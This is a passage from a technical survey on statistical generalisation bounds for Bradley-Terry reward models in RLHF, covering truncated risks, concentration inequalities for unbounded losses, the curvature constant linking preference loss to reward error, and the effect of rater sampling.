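Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, show that maximum likelihood can have infinite expected risk at any sample size, even in a simple setting. They take inputs spread uniformly over a cube and two labels that are equally likely everywhere. The model class contains a function that gives the first label probability 0 in one corner region and probability 1 in the opposite corner. With one-dimensional inputs, for example, each sample has a 1/3 chance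 of falling in one of these two regions with the label that the function predicts. If all 100 samples in a dataset do so, the function fits them perfectly and training may select it. The probability of this is about 2 × 10^(−48), but an infinite loss with any positive probability makes the expectation infinite. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can ignore such an event.

To keep the expectation finite, Bos and Schmidt-Hieber limit the log-ratio of true to predicted probability to at most C. For two choices with true probabilities p_1 and p_2 and predictions q_1 and q_2, the truncated KL risk is the average over comparisons of

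p_1 min(C, log(p_1/q_1)) + p_2 min(C, log(p_2/q_2)).

The truncated risk is never negative if C is at least 2. The cap has no effect if every predicted probability is at least exp(−C), but this again requires bounded reward differences. If some predicted probabilities are lower, the truncated risk can be much smaller than the original. For example, if raters are evenly split and the model gives one choice a probability of 10^(−10), the KL divergence is 10.8 nats, but the truncated version with C = 2 is only 0.65.

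Sun and colleagues apply this risk to Bradley-Terry reward models. Their reward is a sparse neural network on fixed embeddings with d coordinates. They assume that the true reward is smooth, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that extreme preference probabilities are rare. Under these conditions the truncated risk is at most a constant times

C φ_n L log²(n),

where L is the depth of the network and, ignoring constants, φ_n is n raised to the power −(1+α)s/((1+α)s + d). Here s measures the smoothness of the reward and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how rare extreme probabilities are. The cap multiplies the whole bound, as it does in Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's results.

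The theorem shows that the truncated risk goes to zero, but the rate is slow for embeddings of realistic size. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponent in the rate is −4/4,100, so collecting a million times as many comparisons would reduce φ_n by only 1.3%.

The condition on extreme probabilities requires the chance that a true preference probability falls below t to be at most a constant times t^α. A probability below t corresponds to a true reward difference of roughly −log(1/t) or less, so the condition is equivalent to a tail condition on rewards. The chance of a difference larger than v in magnitude must fall at least as fast as exp(−αv). Sun and colleagues interpret this as a restriction on which pairs are compared, since it excludes designs that often pair responses of very different quality.

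### Floors on predicted probabilities

Another way to limit the loss is to assume that no predicted probability is below some ε > 0. Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOTE*, make this assumption in a paper on recommending the next product to a shopper. Their model makes several predictions at once. With a single prediction, the gap in their theorem reduces to

(2/ε) × (Rademacher complexity of the predicted probabilities) + log(1/ε) √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

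The confidence term depends only logarithmically on the floor ε, but the complexity term scales with 1/ε because the slope of −log p can be as large as 1/ε in magnitude.

For reward models, this route gives a far looser bound than necessary. If reward differences lie between −10 and 10, then ε = 0.000045. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so the complexity of the predicted probabilities is at most a quarter of R_n(M). The complexity part of the bound can then be as large as 11,000 R_n(M), compared with 2 R_n(M) when using reward differences. In the example with B = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, this increases the complexity part from 0.063 to 348 nats.

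Applying contraction separately to the logarithm and the sigmoid gives a looser bound because it multiplies their largest slopes, which never occur at the same point. The logarithm's slope, 1/p, is large only where p is small, and there the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), is close to zero. The slope of the combined function is 1 − p in absolute value, which is below 1 everywhere. Applying contraction once, to the combined function, preserves this cancellation.

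A floor on the choice probability can still be useful if it comes from the model of the raters. Suppose a rater flips a coin with probability 2ε and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of the observed choice is then ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). Its negative logarithm has a range of log((1 − ε)/ε), and the slope in m is still below 1 in magnitude. With ε = 0.01, the range is 4.6, the confidence part is 0.018, and the floored loss exceeds the ordinary preference loss by at most 0.02. However, the floor applies only to predicted choices, and policy optimisation uses the reward r(x, y), which remains unbounded.

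### Tail conditions in place of a maximum

McDiarmid's inequality depends on the largest possible change from replacing one input. If large changes are rare enough, a typical size should be sufficient. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, makes this precise for quantities that change by no more than the distance between the old and new input. His inequality replaces the diameter of the input space, which is the greatest distance between two points, with a "subgaussian diameter". To define it, draw two independent inputs, take the distance between them and attach a random sign. The subgaussian diameter is the smallest Δ for which this signed distance D satisfies

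E exp(λD) ≤ exp(λ²Δ²/2) for every λ.

For Gaussian inputs, the ordinary diameter is infinite but Δ is finite. Kontorovich used the result to derive a generalisation bound for unbounded losses based on algorithmic stability, which measures how much a learned model depends on any single training example. He described the bound as apparently the first of its kind.

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, extend the approach to heavier tails. They measure the size of a random variable Z by how fast its moments grow. With ‖Z‖_p = (E|Z|^p)^(1/p), the sub-Gaussian norm is the largest value of ‖Z‖_p/√p over p ≥ 1, and the sub-exponential norm is the largest value of ‖Z‖_p/p. The exponential, chi-squared and Poisson distributions have finite sub-exponential norms but infinite sub-Gaussian ones. Suppose that varying any one of n inputs, with the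 others fixed, makes a quantity Q fluctuate around its mean with sub-exponential norm at most a. Then

P(Q − E Q > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4e²na² + 2eat)).

The tail is approximately Gaussian for small t, where the first term in the denominator dominates, but falls only exponentially once t is large enough for the second term to dominate. When Q is an average, a is proportional to 1/n, so this change happens at a t that doesn't depend on n. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons produces deviations far below that t, so the bound is only slightly looser with sub-exponential tails than with Gaussian ones.

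Maurer and Pontil's corollary for linear functions with a 1-Lipschitz loss covers the preference loss almost as it stands. They write the loss as a function of ⟨w, x⟩ − z, where z is a number to be predicted. Setting x to the feature difference d and z to zero gives a linear reward model. If n ≥ log(1/δ), the gap is at most

(8W/√n) × (sub-exponential norm of ‖d‖) × (1 + 2e √log(1/δ)).

In the Gaussian example, the norm of ‖d‖ is at most 10 and the bound is 2.63 nats. The bound stays vacuous until n reaches about 1.4 million. Most of its size comes from constants chosen for simplicity. Another inequality in the same paper uses fourth moments for the main term, and applying it directly to G gives a confidence part of 0.159.

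These norms can also help with rewards that are formally bounded. Maurer and Pontil show that if a variable has mean zero, never exceeds 1 in absolute value and exceeds ε with probability at most ε, its sub-exponential norm is at most 2/(e log(1/ε)). For example, if a mean-zero variable never exceeds 128 in absolute value and exceeds 1.28 at most 1% of the time, its norm is at most 20.5. The improvement over 128 is modest because the norm also depends on the rare large values.

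### Second moments alone

Some guarantee is still possible if the feature differences have a finite mean square. The Efron-Stein inequality bounds the variance of G by half the sum, over comparisons, of the mean squared change in G when an independent copy replaces that comparison. Replacing a comparison with feature difference d by one with feature difference d̃ changes G by at most W‖d − d̃‖/n, and E‖d − d̃‖² is at most 2k in the Gaussian example. The variance of G is therefore at most W²k/n = 0.001, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a confidence part of W √(k/(nδ)), or 0.141 at δ = 0.05.

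This is slightly better than the 0.159 from Maurer and Pontil's fourth-moment inequality, although it assumes much less. But the Chebyshev term is much larger when δ is small. At δ = 0.000001, it is 31.6 nats, while the fourth-moment inequality gives 0.35. Both have the same 1/√n rate, so the advantage of stronger tail conditions is a smaller term at high confidence.

Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, proves a bound of this kind for unbounded Lipschitz losses. He replaces McDiarmid's inequality with a concentration inequality for heavy-tailed data and assumes only finite second moments. His theorem is about regression, but it covers the preference loss if the reward difference is treated as the prediction and zero as the target. The confidence term is proportional to 1/(δ√n), with a constant of 236. It comes to 149 nats in the Gaussian example, so the theorem is useful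 for its rate and weak assumptions but not for a numerical bound at this sample size.

### Changes that depend on the sample

The results of Kontorovich and the Lipschitz-class theorem of Maurer and Pontil require one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. Birrell (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives*, allows the constant to vary with the input. Let Q be a function of independent inputs z_1 to z_n, and suppose that replacing z_i by z̃_i changes Q by at most h_i. This limit may depend on z_i, on z̃_i and on all the later inputs. Suppose also that the h_i have finite means and that, for 0 ≤ λ < K,

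E cosh(λh_i) ≤ exp(ξ_i(λ)),

where cosh(a) is the average of exp(a) and exp(−a). Then

P(Q − E Q ≥ t) ≤ exp(−sup over 0 ≤ λ < K of [λt − Σ_i ξ_i(λ)]).

The proof conditions on the inputs one at a time. Let V_i be the change in the conditional expectation of Q when z_i is revealed, so the V_i sum to Q − E Q. Each V_i is the average change in Q when z_i is replaced, taken over the later inputs and an independent copy of z_i. By Jensen's inequality, moving this average outside the exponential can only increase the result. Swapping z_i with its copy then turns the exponential into a cosh. Since cosh increases with the absolute value of its argument, h_i can replace the actual difference. Multiplying the n factors and applying Markov's inequality to exp(λ(Q − E Q)) completes the proof.

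If every h_i equals a constant c, the theorem gives a deviation of c √(2n log(1/δ)), twice the value from McDiarmid's inequality. Birrell attributes the factor of 2 to the Jensen step, which the proof needs to handle unbounded differences.

Birrell's application is denoising score matching, a method for training diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training objective is a squared error that involves Gaussian noise, so it is unbounded even when the images are bounded. It also becomes more sensitive to the noise as the noise grows, so no single Lipschitz constant covers it. The algorithm can reuse each image with many fresh draws of noise, and much of the paper measures the benefit of this reuse. Human comparisons have no equivalent noise that can be redrawn at will, so only the version of the bound without reuse matters for reward models.

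### A derivation for the preference loss

Birrell doesn't discuss preference data. The derivation below applies his theorem to the linear reward with Gaussian features, taking Q to be G and checking each hypothesis in turn. It is not a published result.

1. **Independent inputs.** As in the bounded case, the n comparisons must be independent, or n must count prompts.

2. **A limit on each change.** Replacing one comparison changes G by at most 1/n times the largest change in loss over the class. The preference loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a limit of W‖d − d̃‖/n. By the triangle inequality this is at most h = W(‖u‖ + ‖ũ‖)/n. The labels have now dropped out, so the result makes no assumption about how raters choose.

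3. **A finite mean.** The mean of ‖u‖ is at most √k, so h has a finite mean.

4. **A bound on the cosh.** Write μ for the mean of ‖u‖. Because ‖u‖ is a 1-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector, E exp(λ‖u‖) ≤ exp(λμ + λ²/2) for every λ, positive or negative. Independence of u and ũ then gives E cosh(λ(‖u‖ + ‖ũ‖)) ≤ exp(λ²) cosh(2λμ). Since cosh(a) ≤ exp(a²/2) and μ² ≤ k, this is at most exp((2k + 1)λ²). It holds for every λ, so K is infinite.

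Replacing λ by λW/n and adding the n terms gives Σ_i ξ_i(λ) = (2k + 1)W²λ²/n. The supremum of λt minus this sum is nt²/(4(2k + 1)W²). Setting it equal to log(1/δ), solving for t and adding the complexity part gives the final bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector of norm at most W satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2W √(k/n) + 2W √((2k + 1) log(1/δ)/n).

With k = 100, W = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two parts are 0.063 and 0.155, so the total gap is 0.22 nats. Kontorovich's theorem gives the same numbers, because W‖d − d̃‖ is a distance. Birrell's version is needed when the slope of the reward depends on the features. If the reward is quadratic, φᵀAφ with the norm of A at most W, moving from φ to φ̃ can change it by up to W(‖φ‖ + ‖φ̃‖)‖φ − φ̃‖. This bound has the same form as the limit in Birrell's application. For Gaussian features it has sub-exponential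 tails, so K is finite and the confidence part still shrinks like 1/√n.

To bound the excess loss over the best model in the class, Birrell bounds the gap in both directions. This doubles both parts of the bound and gives 0.44 nats. As in the bounded case, the second direction concerns only one fixed function. Applying the theorem separately to that function, with a failure probability of δ/2 for each direction, reduces the total to 0.25 nats.

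The table gives the confidence part of each method's bound, in nats, for the Gaussian example with 100,000 comparisons. Where a method uses a cap, the figure includes the bias.

| Method | What it uses about the comparisons | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 in the proof | Gaussian reward differences for each model | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Best cap for each δ | Mean square of each model's reward differences | 0.105 | 0.154 |
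| Efron-Stein and Chebyshev | Mean square of ‖d‖ | 0.141 | 31.6 |
| Birrell | Gaussian features | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| Maurer and Pontil, fourth moments | Fourth moment and sub-exponential norm of ‖d‖ | 0.159 | 0.350 |
| Maurer and Pontil, linear corollary | Sub-exponential norm of ‖d‖ | 2.38 | 5.11 |
| Lederer | Mean square of ‖d‖ | 149 | 7.5 million |

Capping does best here because its bias depends on one model at a time. For any fixed weight vector, a typical reward difference is about 1. The other methods allow for the weight vector that gives the largest reward difference on each comparison, which is about 10 in 100 dimensions. That weight vector changes from one comparison to the next, so this allowance is probably much too large. The average loss of one fixed model has a standard error of at most 0.0032.

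None of these conditions is easy to check, because they concern the tails of the distribution that produced the comparisons, and 100,000 comparisons contain little information about one-in-a-million events. The conditions also don't bound the tails of the reward error under an optimised policy, because that policy produces different responses from those in the comparisons.

### Complexity with a local Lipschitz constant

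The linear example had a simple formula for R_n(M). For other classes, Birrell's appendix gives a general bound on Rademacher complexity that also avoids boundedness. Suppose that the reward difference on comparison z changes by at most L(z) times the distance between two parameter vectors. The number L(z) is a local Lipschitz constant, and it may grow without limit as z varies. If the parameters lie in the unit ball of a k-dimensional space, the complexity is at most

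32 √(E[L(z)²]) √(k/n).

The bound requires only that L(z) have a finite second moment. Birrell notes that earlier work on generative adversarial networks needed sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential tails for comparable error bounds. The same bound applies to the preference loss by contraction. A constant added to every score, such as the bias of the final layer, cancels in the reward difference, so it does not need to be bounded.

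The proof first treats the training comparisons as fixed. If two parameter vectors are ε apart, the root mean square distance between their reward differences is at most ε times the root mean square of the L(z_i). A finite set of parameter vectors that comes within ε of every point in the ball therefore approximates the whole class of reward models to within this error. Dudley's entropy integral combines such approximations at all scales into a bound on the complexity. After averaging over datasets, the bound depends on L(z) only through its second moment.

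The general bound has a large constant and depends explicitly on the number of parameters, k. In the Gaussian example, L(z) is ‖d‖, whose mean square is 100, and the general bound on R_n(M) is 10.1. The direct calculation also needs only a second moment and gives 0.032, which is 320 times smaller. For the complexity part to fall below 0.693, the general bound requires n to exceed about 8,500 × k × E[L(z)²]. In the Gaussian example, this is 85 million comparisons, while the direct calculation requires 833. A reward model that trains all the weights of a language model has billions of parameters, so the general bound would be vacuous at any realistic sample size unless E[L(z)²] were extremely small.

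## From low preference loss to accurate rewards

The bounds so far limit the expected preference loss L of the fitted model r̂. But an optimiser maximises r̂ itself, so a low loss helps only if it implies accurate rewards. We assume for now that the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model and that its reward, r*, belongs to the hypothesis class. Then r* has the lowest expected loss, and the excess loss of r̂ is L(r̂) − L(r*).

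### What comparisons can identify

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the probability that raters prefer one response to another determines the reward difference between them. No number of comparisons can determine the rewards themselves, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these differences unchanged. The algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by scoring a policy by its average reward minus the average reward of a reference distribution, so that the unknown constants cancel.

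Responses to the same prompt share one constant only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the difference between the rewards of A and C could be anything. A link that rests on very few of the comparisons is nearly as bad as a missing one. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of the links among a fixed set of K responses by a number λ. Once the errors in the K rewards are all shifted by the same amount so that they add up to zero, λ is the largest number for which the mean squared error in the compared differences is always at least λ times the sum of the squared errors in the rewards. Comparing all pairs equally often gives the highest possible value, λ = 2/(K − 1). In one of the paper's examples, raters compare A with B and B with C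 equally often, but C with D only once. With 100,001 comparisons in total, λ is about 1/75,000, so the reward of D can be badly wrong while the average error on compared pairs stays tiny.

### The curvature constant

Take one pair of responses, and let m* and m̂ be the true and learned reward differences, first response minus second. Raters prefer the first with probability σ(m*), so a model that assigns the difference m has an expected loss on this pair of

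φ(m) = −σ(m*) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(m*)) log σ(−m).

Its derivatives are φ'(m) = σ(m) − σ(m*) and φ''(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). The first derivative is zero at m = m*, so Taylor's theorem gives

φ(m̂) − φ(m*) = ½ σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) (m̂ − m*)²

for some w between m* and m̂. If all rewards lie between −B and B, then w lies between −2B and 2B, and σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) is at least 1/κ, where

κ = 2 + exp(2B) + exp(−2B).

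This κ is the curvature constant. Averaging over pairs gives

E (m̂ − m*)² ≤ 2κ [L(r̂) − L(r*)].

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves this inequality for comparisons between whole sequences of actions. The factor 2κ, about 44,000 at B = 5, is the same constant that made the fast rate unhelpful there. If the reference policy draws the two responses independently, the left-hand side is twice the average variance of the error r̂ − r* within a prompt, and this variance is therefore at most κ times the excess loss.

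The running example has a linear reward, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. With B = 1, κ is 9.5 and the excess loss is at most 0.030, so the root-mean-square error in reward differences is at most 0.75. This bound is informative because a constant reward could have an error of up to 2. With B = 5, κ is about 22,000 and the excess loss is at most 0.149, which gives an error bound of 81. The largest possible error is only 20, and a constant reward's error is at most 10. Bringing the bound down to 10 would take about 430 million comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is lower than a constant reward's maximum error only when B is below about 2.6.

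The exponential growth reflects a real shortage of information. Raters choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons when the true reward difference is 10, and about once in 163,000 when it is 12. In 10,000 comparisons of such a pair, the expected number of times raters choose the worse response is 0.45 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so no method that uses only raters' choices can reliably tell them apart.

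However, κ is the constant for the worst pairs. On pairs whose true and learned differences both lie between −2 and 2, the constant is 9.5 regardless of B. Because the excess loss is non-negative on every pair, these pairs contribute at most 2.8 to the mean squared error in the example with B = 5. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used for ranking only has to put responses in the right order. For that purpose the exponential disappears. If the learned order is wrong on a pair whose true difference is at least v in size, the excess loss on that pair is at least

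log 2 + σ(v) log σ(v) + σ(−v) log σ(−v),

which is 0.603 for v = 4. An excess loss of 0.149 therefore allows at most 25% of all pairs to have a true difference of 4 or more and be in the wrong order. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty also depends on their size.

### The likelihood route

The excess-loss bound in this calculation came from a uniform bound, which needed a limit on the range of the loss. A different argument, which uses the fact that r̂ maximises the likelihood, needs no such limit. It measures the distance between two choice probabilities p and q by the squared Hellinger distance,

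h²(p, q) = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

1. For a fixed reward r, take the probability that r gives to the observed choice and divide it by the probability that r* gives. The mean of the square root of this ratio is 1 − E h²/2, where E h² is the average squared distance between the predictions of r and r*.

2. For n independent comparisons, the product of these square roots has mean (1 − E h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n E h²/2).

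3. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds exp(−n E h²/2)/δ with probability at most δ.

4. The fitted model's likelihood is at least as high as that of r*, so its product is at least 1. For a class of N rewards, applying step 3 to each with failure probability δ/N gives E h² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

A single comparison can have a very large loss without affecting any of these steps. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues measure complexity by a bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of lower and upper functions needed to closely enclose every member of the class. For linear rewards on d features, the logarithm of this number grows like d log n.

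The curvature constant κ appears again when we convert probabilities into rewards. Since (p − q)² is at most h² and the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ, the squared error in the reward difference is at most κ² h². In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons required for a given policy quality is likewise proportional to κ², which grows like exp(4B). It is also proportional to the square of a coefficient for how well the data cover the target policy.

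A more careful conversion saves one factor of κ. The point with coordinates √p and √(1 − p) lies on a unit circle, and h is the length of the chord between two such points. As the reward difference m changes, the point's angle changes at a rate of ½ √(σ(m)(1 − σ(m))), which is at least 1/(2√κ). Comparing the chord with the arc gives

(m̂ − m*)² ≤ (π²/2) κ h².

The table applies these results with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. The third row uses Ren and Xie's proof that the excess loss of the maximum-likelihood reward is at most c log(N/δ)/n. With the likelihood-ratio constant of 2 + 2B from the discussion of fast rates, c is about 51 at B = 5.

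| Bound on the root-mean-square error in reward differences | B = 1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward, no data | 2 | 10 |
| Uniform bound, linear rewards | 0.75 | 81 |
| Ren and Xie, class of a million rewards | 0.21 | 19 |
| Hellinger distance with κ², class of a million rewards | 0.17 | 404 |
| Hellinger distance with κ, class of a million rewards | 0.13 | 6.0 |

At B = 5, only the last bound guarantees a smaller error than a constant reward would have, and a class of a million rewards is small. For linear rewards on 100 features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is about 1,300 if we ignore constants, and the same method gives an error bound of about 53.

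### Avoiding the exponential with new comparisons

Ren and Xie's 2026 guarantee for fixed preference data keeps the exponential constant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove it in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* by letting the algorithm choose which responses the raters compare. Their R_max is the width of the reward range, or 2B.

The SE-POPO algorithm relies on the fact that comparisons are most informative between responses of similar quality. Suppose a policy produces y and a second model, the sampler, produces y'. If the true reward of y exceeds that of y' by at most 1, then the gap in reward between the best response and y is at most 20 R_max times the gap in their probabilities of beating y'. The initial sampler may be far too weak for this condition to hold. SE-POPO therefore trains a policy against the sampler, makes that policy the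 new sampler, and repeats this about R_max times. Each round improves the sampler by a constant amount until it is good enough.

For preference probabilities that are linear in d features, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is proportional to d R_max⁷/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The factor R_max⁷ improves on exp(R_max) only for very large rewards. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million while exp(R_max) is 22,000, and R_max⁷ becomes smaller only once R_max exceeds about 21.5. The theorem also concerns the quality of the final policy and doesn't show that rewards learned from an existing dataset are any more accurate.

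An ablation with a simpler algorithm supports the reasoning about samplers. When the latest policy generated both responses, its win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When the initial model generated one of the two, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%.

### Deep reward models

A linear reward on frozen features may be unable to represent r*. Luo and colleagues study deep networks that can approximate any sufficiently smooth reward. They split the excess loss into a sampling error, which grows with the size of the network, and an approximation error, which shrinks. To balance the two, they let the depth grow roughly like √n and keep the width independent of n. The squared error in the rewards, summed over the possible responses to a prompt, is then at most of order

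(largest loss × κ/λ) × n^(−s/(d + 2s)),

where s measures the smoothness of the reward, d is the number of inputs, and λ is the strength of the links between responses. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that grows as a power of d. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data.

They then bound the regret, which is the average true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned reward instead of the best one. In general, their bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. It improves if human preferences are clear, meaning that for every t between 0 and ½, raters prefer the best response to a given alternative with probability at most ½ + t on no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)) of the prompts. Close calls are rare when α is close to 1. Under this condition, the exponent on the squared error rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 −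 2α).

A simpler argument gives a larger exponent than 1/(3 − 2α) when α is below 1/2. The response the model picks has a learned reward at least as high as that of the truly best response. The regret on a prompt is therefore at most the sum of the absolute errors on these two responses, and the average regret is at most √2 times the root-mean-square error. This gives an exponent of 1/2 with no condition on preferences. Combining the same inequality with the condition on clear preferences raises the exponent to 1/(2 − α).

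Clearer preferences also increase the curvature constant in the regret bound, which the exponent does not reflect. If the best response leads by a reward difference of 1, raters choose it 73% of the time, and the curvature constant for differences of that size is 5.1. If it leads by 10, close calls are even rarer, but the constant is 22,000. The regret bound is therefore tightest when preferences are clear but far from unanimous.

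Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with 16,384 training comparisons between two responses. As they increased the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13, regret first fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes gave close to the minimum regret. In a second experiment, they replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of pairs affected. The true reward stayed the same throughout, so this experiment shows that unreliable labels increase regret but does not test the condition on reward gaps.

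### Errors in the parameters

Another approach bounds the error in the model's parameters. A separate group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight the parameter error by how strongly each direction affects the reward differences in the data. For a linear reward on k features, the weighted error is simply the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the training pairs. If the training pairs distinguish every direction in parameter space, it is at most

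κ √((k + 2√(k log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n).

With 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, this bound is 0.36 at B = 1, about half the 0.75 from the uniform bound. At B = 5 it is 841, because it is proportional to κ, while the uniform bound is proportional to √κ. Unlike the uniform bound, it also depends on the number of features. With 4,096 features and B = 1, it is 1.99, barely below the 2 guaranteed for a constant reward.

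The main advance is a bound for nonlinear rewards that goes to zero as n grows, whereas the earlier bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao contained a term that stayed positive. The new bound assumes that the reward has bounded first and second derivatives, that the true parameters lie in a sufficiently small allowed set, and that the gradients of the reward differences span every direction in parameter space. The last condition fails whenever a model has more parameters than comparisons, since n gradient vectors cannot span more than n dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward model that trains billions of weights. The paper leaves open whether a useful bound exists when the true parameters lie outside the allowed set.

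The condition on gradients is a useful guide to collecting data for small models. In a simulated robot task with an 84-parameter reward, the group started from 100 comparisons and a model that ordered 73.4% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 trajectories chosen to strengthen the weakest direction raised that share to 96.4%, while adding 50 random ones raised it to 77.4%.

### A loss with constant curvature

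A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it appears to avoid κ. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compares the two losses for methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons. DPO applies the preference loss to differences in the policy's log-ratios, while IPO applies a squared loss. The paper bounds the KL divergence between a benchmark policy and the learned policy, and this bound tightens as the curvature of the loss increases. It therefore favours the squared loss, whose curvature does not fall as the range of log-ratios grows. IPO also outperformed DPO in the paper's experiment on a summarisation benchmark.

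The preference loss and the squared loss estimate different quantities. If raters prefer the first response with probability p, the preference loss is lowest at a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)), while a squared loss with targets of 1 and −1 is lowest at 2p − 1. Converting 2p − 1 back into a Bradley-Terry reward difference can multiply a small error by up to κ/2, so the error bound for the original reward still depends on κ.

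The squared loss also fits poorly if the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. Then 2p − 1 is 0.46 for A against B and for B against C, and 0.76 for A against C. No reward function can match all three values, because matching the first two would make the difference between A and C 0.92. Agarwal and colleagues assume in the main form of their analysis that one policy minimises the loss on every pair, but no policy does so for the squared loss in this example.

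### When no reward in the class fits

Every conversion above assumes that r* is in the class. If raters follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward the class can only approximate, the inequality with 2κ still holds, but the excess loss relative to r* includes the approximation error. At B = 5, an approximation error of 0.001 nats adds 44 to the bound on the mean squared error, however many comparisons the engineers collect.

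If raters don't follow any Bradley-Terry model, there is no r* to recover, and the best reward that training can find is r°, the member of the class with the lowest expected loss. The Taylor argument then has an extra term, because φ'(m) is no longer zero at the difference that r° assigns to each pair. For linear rewards with bounded weight norm, the average of this term cannot be negative, because the set of allowed weight vectors is convex. The excess loss therefore still bounds the distance between r̂ and r°, with the same factor of 2κ.

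Neural networks don't have this property, and the guarantee can fail completely. The class from the earlier example contains two rewards, one that favours longer responses by 1 and one that favours shorter responses by 1. If raters are evenly split, both rewards have an expected loss of 0.813, so each has zero excess loss within the class, but their reward differences are 2 apart on every pair.

Even when r° is unique, it depends on which pairs the raters compare. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry reward gives A, B and C the same score. If it contains only the first two pairs, the best reward fits both exactly, scoring A above B and B above C by 0.85 each. A then scores 1.69 above C, so the reward predicts that 84% of raters prefer A to C, when 70% prefer C. More comparisons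 of A with B and B with C would only make the model converge to this wrong prediction.

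## How raters and label formats change the bound

The bounds so far assume that the n comparisons are independent. But a rater who dislikes long answers will mark them down repeatedly, so that rater's hundredth comparison is weaker evidence about other people's preferences than a new rater's first.

### Counting raters as well as comparisons

Barreto and colleagues assume that J raters are a random sample of the people the reward model will serve, and that each rater judges q pairs. For a reward model fixed in advance, they average the loss over each rater's pairs, much as one can average over pairs that share a prompt, which gives J independent values. Each has variance V_w/q + V_b, where V_w is the typical variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons and V_b is the variance between raters in their long-run average loss. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the averages shows that, with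 probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss and the expected loss differ by at most

[Cg + √(C²g² + 18gJ(V_w/q + V_b))] / (3J),

where g = log(2/δ) and C is the largest possible loss. The paper states the result for its rescaled loss, where C = 1.

As the number of pairs per rater, q, grows, V_w/q goes to zero and the other terms don't change. The bound therefore tends to a positive constant, because extra labels from the same 100 people can't show what everyone else thinks. If the number of raters, J, grows instead, the bound goes to zero even if each rater judges only one pair.

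Suppose V_w = 0.2 and V_b = 0.05, so raters' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.22 nats. With C = 10 (corresponding to B = 5) and δ = 0.05, a budget of 10,000 comparisons gives the results below. The last row shows the limit for 100 raters.

| Raters J | Comparisons per rater q | Standard error of the training loss | Bound on the gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
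| 1,000 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.261 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.022 | 0.260 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one comparison per rater. With 100 raters, the 10,000 comparisons have the same standard error as 481 independent ones.

Most of the 0.261, however, comes from the terms containing C rather than from disagreement between raters. These terms contribute 2Cg/(3J) = 0.246 even if both variances are zero, because the proof allows each rater's average to lie anywhere between 0 and C. If all raters had the same preferences, the bound could count all 10,000 comparisons as independent. The standard errors, which differ by a factor of 4.6, are a better guide to the effect of using few raters than the bounds, which differ by a factor of 17.5.

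Under the same assumptions, the bound for InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors never falls below 0.63 nats, however many pairs they judge. This floor applies only when the aim is to predict other people's preferences. When predicting the preferences of the same contractors, the raters are fixed and V_b drops out of the bound.

A bound for the whole class of reward models also needs a complexity term. Barreto and colleagues first use a covering number, the number of reward models needed to approximate every loss in the class to within α. Their general estimate raises 1/α to the number of possible combinations of user, prompt and response pair. This exponent far exceeds the size of any dataset, so the bound is vacuous unless the class is restricted.

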